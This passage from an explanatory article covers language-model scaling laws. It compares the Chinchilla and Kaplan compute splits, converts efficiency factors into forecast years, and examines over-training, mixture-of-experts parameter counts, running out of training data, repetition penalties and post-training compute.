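The gain grows because the two recipes roughly agree for small models but differ more as models get larger. At the compute budget Gundlach and colleagues used, the corrected coefficients lower the gain from 3.7-fold to about 2.4-fold. The larger figures are hypothetical, since no developer is known to have followed Kaplan's advice at 10²⁶ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues caution that the actual recipe is unclear for many models.

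The Chinchilla split's advantage over Kaplan's recipe grows with compute, so measuring progress against the older recipe can mislead forecasters. A developer who adopted the Chinchilla split in 2022 and then only trained larger models would appear to make further progress every year, even though its method had not changed. Gundlach and colleagues make this criticism of forecasts that assume smooth yearly efficiency gains regardless of compute, and they name *AI 2027* and GATE, an economic model of AI automation, as examples.

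### From factors to years

What a factor means for a forecast date depends on how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. If it grows g-fold a year, a change of factor f in the requirement moves the date by

t = ln f / ln g years.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, gives two values for g, the yearly growth in effective compute. Cotra had expected growth of about 3.6-fold a year, as had Tom Davidson in a 2023 successor to her model. Later data and projections from Epoch AI put it at 10.7-fold.

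| Change in compute | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (saving on Gopher's loss) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3.7-fold (Gundlach's estimate) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10-fold (Hilton's correction) | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 100-fold (corrected Direct Approach) | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 352-fold (LSTMs to transformers) | 4.6 | 2.5 |

At either growth rate, the 2022 dispute concerned a difference of a year or two at most. Hilton's "few years" would require slower growth, which is possible later because spending cannot grow faster than the world economy forever. The Direct Approach includes such a limit, which helps explain why a hundredfold change moved its median by ten years rather than two to four.

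An error in the growth rate changes a forecast far more because it compounds every year. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020. That would take about 22 years if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 if it grew 10.7-fold. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error in Cotra's forecast to the growth rate. Her estimates of spending and the price of compute were close, but she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the later estimate was 200%. She had relied mainly on a single study of image recognition, and had said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had researched least. When John Crox put Epoch's newer numbers into Davidson's model in 2025, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

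By then, many forecasters had turned to a more direct measure of what AI can do. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) bases its forecast on the trend in time horizons for software engineering, which doesn't require estimating parameters or tokens. Forecasters still have to decide how long a horizon is enough. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team, the group behind *AI 2027*, guessed that AI would begin to seriously speed up its own development at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months. Redwood Research expects the measure to lose much of its meaning once models can complete month-long tasks 80% of the time.

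## Why do developers now train far past the ratio, and what does that do to forecasts?

Many developers now deliberately train on 200 or more tokens per parameter. By the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, a developer who trains at 200 could have reached the same loss with 39% less training compute. But the Chinchilla rule minimises only training compute, and a deployed model also uses about two operations per parameter for every token it processes for users. A smaller model therefore keeps saving compute for as long as people use it. Researchers call it over-training when developers use more tokens per parameter than is compute-optimal, usually for this reason.

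### When over-training pays

Suppose that α = β = 0.35 in the loss formula and that the compute-optimal ratio is 20. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, rewrote the formula for equal exponents in terms of training compute C and the ratio M = D/N:

L = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) × C^−η,

where η is α/2, here 0.175, and a and b are constants. The bracket is smallest at M = 20. At M = 200 it is 8.2% larger, and cancelling that increase takes 1.082^(1/0.175), or about 1.57, times the compute. Since C = 6MN², the model with the same loss is √(10/1.57), or about 2.5, times smaller.

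For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the over-trained equivalent has 28 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion training tokens. Training it takes an extra 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, but serving it takes about 85 billion fewer operations per token, so it uses less compute overall after serving about 4 trillion tokens. The table repeats this calculation for other ratios, always matching the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model.

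| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Served tokens to break even with a ratio of 20 | Served tokens at which this ratio is cheapest overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 51 billion | 2.0 trillion | 1.04-fold | 0.6 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
| 100 | 35 billion | 3.5 trillion | 1.25-fold | 2.1 trillion | 8 trillion |
| 200 | 28 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.57-fold | 4 trillion | 21 trillion |
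| 1,000 | 18 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5-fold | 14 trillion | 160 trillion |

A ratio can break even with 20 training tokens per parameter without being the best choice. A developer who expects to serve 4 trillion tokens would use the same total compute for training and serving at a ratio of 200 as at 20, but 13% less at about 65.

In the rewritten formula, the ratio changes the size of the penalty but not the exponent on compute, so over-training should raise the loss above the floor E by the same factor at any scale. Gadre and colleagues tested this with 104 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, at ratios from 5 to 640. On a logarithmic plot of loss above E against compute, the models at each ratio fell on a line, and the lines were nearly parallel. The team could use small runs to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as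 much compute as those runs.

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full treatment of the trade-off. Earlier work had calculated the extra training compute alone, or the best split for a single volume of use. Sardana's team fixed the loss and looked for the model size N and training tokens D that minimise total compute, 6ND + 2N × (tokens served). They solved this numerically because it has no closed-form solution. To match a compute-optimal model of 30 billion parameters while serving 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data, which cuts total compute by 28%. For a 7-billion-parameter model serving only 100 billion tokens, the best alternative is barely different, with 6 billion parameters and 18% more data. These figures use DeepMind's original coefficients, so the error in that fit affects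 them too. They also assume that the developer can estimate demand before training starts.

DeepMind's runs had mostly stayed below about 100 tokens per parameter, so nobody knew whether the formula held at much higher ratios. The researcher Harm de Vries had suggested that a model below about 30% of the compute-optimal size could never match the compute-optimal model's loss, however much text it was trained on. The formula implies a lower limit, about 14% of the compute-optimal size with the exponents used above. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, at ratios from 10 to 10,000. Loss kept falling throughout, although only the smallest model went beyond 1,000. But loss fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary ratios predicts, so the last row of the table above probably understates the compute needed to train at 1,000.

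### Many attempts at each question

Serving a model takes even more compute when it makes several attempts at the same problem. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, set one compute budget for training and another for answering. Within those budgets, they chose the model size N, the training tokens D and the number of attempts k that give the best chance of at least one correct answer. The answering budget limits 2N × k, so a model half the size gets twice as many attempts.

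They fitted their formulas to 106 saved models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, 21 of which they had over-trained themselves, and tested them on eight simple tasks. The over-trained models did better on all eight. Given about 27 attempts per passage, a model with 37 million parameters completed 49.9% of passages in LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word. The best compute-optimal model, with 455 million parameters, had about two attempts per passage and completed 27.3%. At the training budget they used, the smaller model's ratio works out to roughly 3,000 tokens per parameter. Fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) lowered the recommended ratio somewhat, but not back to Chinchilla's, and over-trained models still did better on all three tasks used for fine-tuning.

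Every model in the experiment had fewer than a billion parameters, so the recommendations for larger models are extrapolations. The score also counts a question as solved if any attempt is right. That suits work where a computer can check the answers, such as code with tests, but it overstates the benefit where nobody can tell which attempt is correct.

### What developers actually do

Epoch AI has compiled the ratios of released models. Those below are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

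| Model | Released | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 22 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 29 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 19 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 248 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 438 |

For about a year, the largest open models stayed close to the rule. Then Meta trained a new 70-billion-parameter model on more than seven times as much data as its previous model of that size. The tutorial *Scaling laws* quotes Meta's explanation that its 405-billion-parameter flagship was about compute-optimal by its own scaling laws, but that it trained its smaller models for much longer because they then perform better at the same inference budget.

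Companies that keep their models' sizes secret seem to have made the same choice. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) used prices and serving speeds to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, compared with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. If model size had kept growing at its earlier rate, it would have reached nearly 10 trillion parameters by then. Erdil attributes the decline mainly to the surge in demand after ChatGPT, but also to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. He did not expect models to keep shrinking, partly because the switch from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's could happen only once.

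### Which parameters count?

Many of the largest recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. Their ratio of training tokens to parameters depends heavily on whether one counts all the parameters or only the active ones. The table combines Epoch AI's figures for DeepSeek-V3 with figures from Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) and DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V4 (2026).

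| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 21 | 673 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,460 |

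Compute should be calculated from active parameters, because the model doesn't use the others to process a given token. For DeepSeek-V3, 6ND with active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's figure of 3.4 × 10²⁴, whereas total parameters would give 18 times as much. But the inactive parameters still add to what the model can learn, so a ratio of 400 tokens per active parameter does not show that DeepSeek over-trained the model twentyfold. Ratios near 20 tokens per total parameter do not show that these developers followed the Chinchilla rule either, since DeepMind derived it from dense models. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro and V4-Flash on almost the same amount of text, although their total parameter counts differ more than fivefold, which suggests that the amount of available data determined the number of training tokens.

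### Errors in inferring compute from size

A forecaster who knows only a model's size might assume D = 20N and estimate its training compute as 120N². For Llama 3 70B, this gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the actual 15 trillion tokens, 6ND gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the estimate is too low by a factor of more than ten. This factor is proportional to the actual number of tokens per parameter. For Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, the estimate would be too low by a factor of only about two.

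For mixture-of-experts models, a forecaster also has to choose whether to multiply total or active parameters by 20. The model card *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. At 20 tokens per active parameter, the model would have trained on 2 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 20 per total parameter, it would have trained on 56 trillion tokens, using 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 27 times as much. A forecaster therefore needs the number of training tokens, or an independent estimate of compute from chips and training time.

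Estimating data from compute is safer than the reverse, because at fixed compute the number of tokens grows only with the square root of the ratio. For a dense model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, raising the ratio from 20 to 200 increases the data requirement from 18 trillion tokens to 58 trillion and cuts the model's size from about 910 billion parameters to 290 billion.

### Did the data run out?

In September 2022, Nardo predicted that developers would adopt DeepMind's split and therefore run out of public text sooner. Nardo used nostalgebraist's estimate that 3.2 trillion tokens of public text were available. Training sets would have reached that size in May 2025 on the pre-Chinchilla trend, but would reach it in December 2023 under DeepMind's original formula. After that, all further growth in compute would have to go into larger models.

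The first prediction held for the large open models of 2023 but failed the next year, when developers trained far past the ratio. The second was right about demand but too low on supply. Falcon-180B used 3.5 trillion tokens in September 2023, three months ahead of Nardo's date, and Llama 3 used 15 trillion seven months later. If Nardo had set no limit on supply, the same trend would have given about 40 trillion tokens by mid-2026, not far above the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

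Later estimates of the supply are about a hundred times larger than Nardo's. Longterm Wiki gives Epoch AI's figure as about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, projected to run out between 2026 and 2032. New writing will add little. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for pre-training (the main training run on text) grows fourfold. At a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, fourfold growth in compute doubles the demand for tokens every year. Starting from 33 trillion in 2026, demand would reach 300 trillion in 2029.

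Over-training brings that date forward. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model would need all 300 trillion tokens at 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At 200 tokens per parameter, it would need them at a tenth of that compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it would reach that level about 1.7 years sooner.

### Repeating the text

Exhausting the supply of new text would not end training, because developers can use the same text more than once. An influential 2023 formula by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues treated each further pass as worth less than the one before, but never as harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that too many passes do raise the loss on new text, because the model overfits: it learns the particular text it has seen instead of patterns that carry over. They trained hundreds of models with 15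 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 16 passes, and added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form, it is

P × R × N/U,

where U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and P a fitted constant. The penalty is worse for large models and small datasets.

Lovelace and colleagues then trained the model each formula recommended given 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and lower is better.

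| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff's | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace's | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

The winning model saw about 0.7 tokens per parameter, counting repeats. Scarce data therefore lowers the best ratio, while serving costs raise it. A forecaster who expects data to run out should expect models to grow again, as Nardo did, unless developers find better ways to reuse text.

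Some training methods may get more out of limited data. Lovelace and colleagues cut the overfitting constant P by about 70% by strengthening weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Kim and colleagues combined much stronger weight decay with ensembles, groups of separately trained models whose predictions they averaged. With 200 million tokens, their best ensemble matched what the standard method would achieve with 3.75 times as much data, and they estimate that unlimited compute would raise this to at most 5.17 times. They also trained a single small model to imitate an ensemble eight times its size, and it kept 83% of the gain. If a fivefold gain held at full scale, it would delay running out of data by a little over two years at the growth rate above. But Kim and colleagues' largest dataset had 1.6 billion tokens, about 1/20,000 as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.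 *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models, which now need the most text, overfit more to repeated data than dense models do.

### Compute outside the formula

The formula C = 6ND covers only pre-training. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the model's parameters are adjusted to make successful answers more likely. Generating the attempts takes about 2N operations per token, and learning from them takes about 6N more, but the D that a developer reports for pre-training doesn't include those tokens. To build DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, used reinforcement learning on each, and then trained one model to imitate them all.

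This spending has already broken the trend of rising pre-training compute. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article on the AI news site Transformer, reports Epoch AI's finding that OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. On the earlier trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI had too few chips for such a run alongside its other work, and training models to reason offered similar gains for much less compute. By then, the compute used for this later training was becoming comparable to that used for pre-training. When the two are equal, 6ND gives only half of the total training compute, because it counts only pre-training.

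Text written by other models creates a similar gap. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, so writing the text takes more compute than training on it if the model that writes it is more than three times the size of the one being trained. The advice on repetition can also change after pre-training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repeating examples of long step-by-step reasoning substantially improved results in fine-tuning.

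Reasoning models also strengthen the case for over-training. If a model writes 10 hidden tokens of reasoning for each token the user sees, the 28-billion-parameter model in the worked example saves enough inference compute to offset its extra training after about 0.4 trillion visible tokens instead of 4 trillion. But inference compute can replace training compute only to a limited extent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer who cuts training compute tenfold needs about 25 times as much inference compute to make up for it. Larger models also gain more from each extra token on hard, long tasks, so the best performance still requires large amounts of both training and inference compute.
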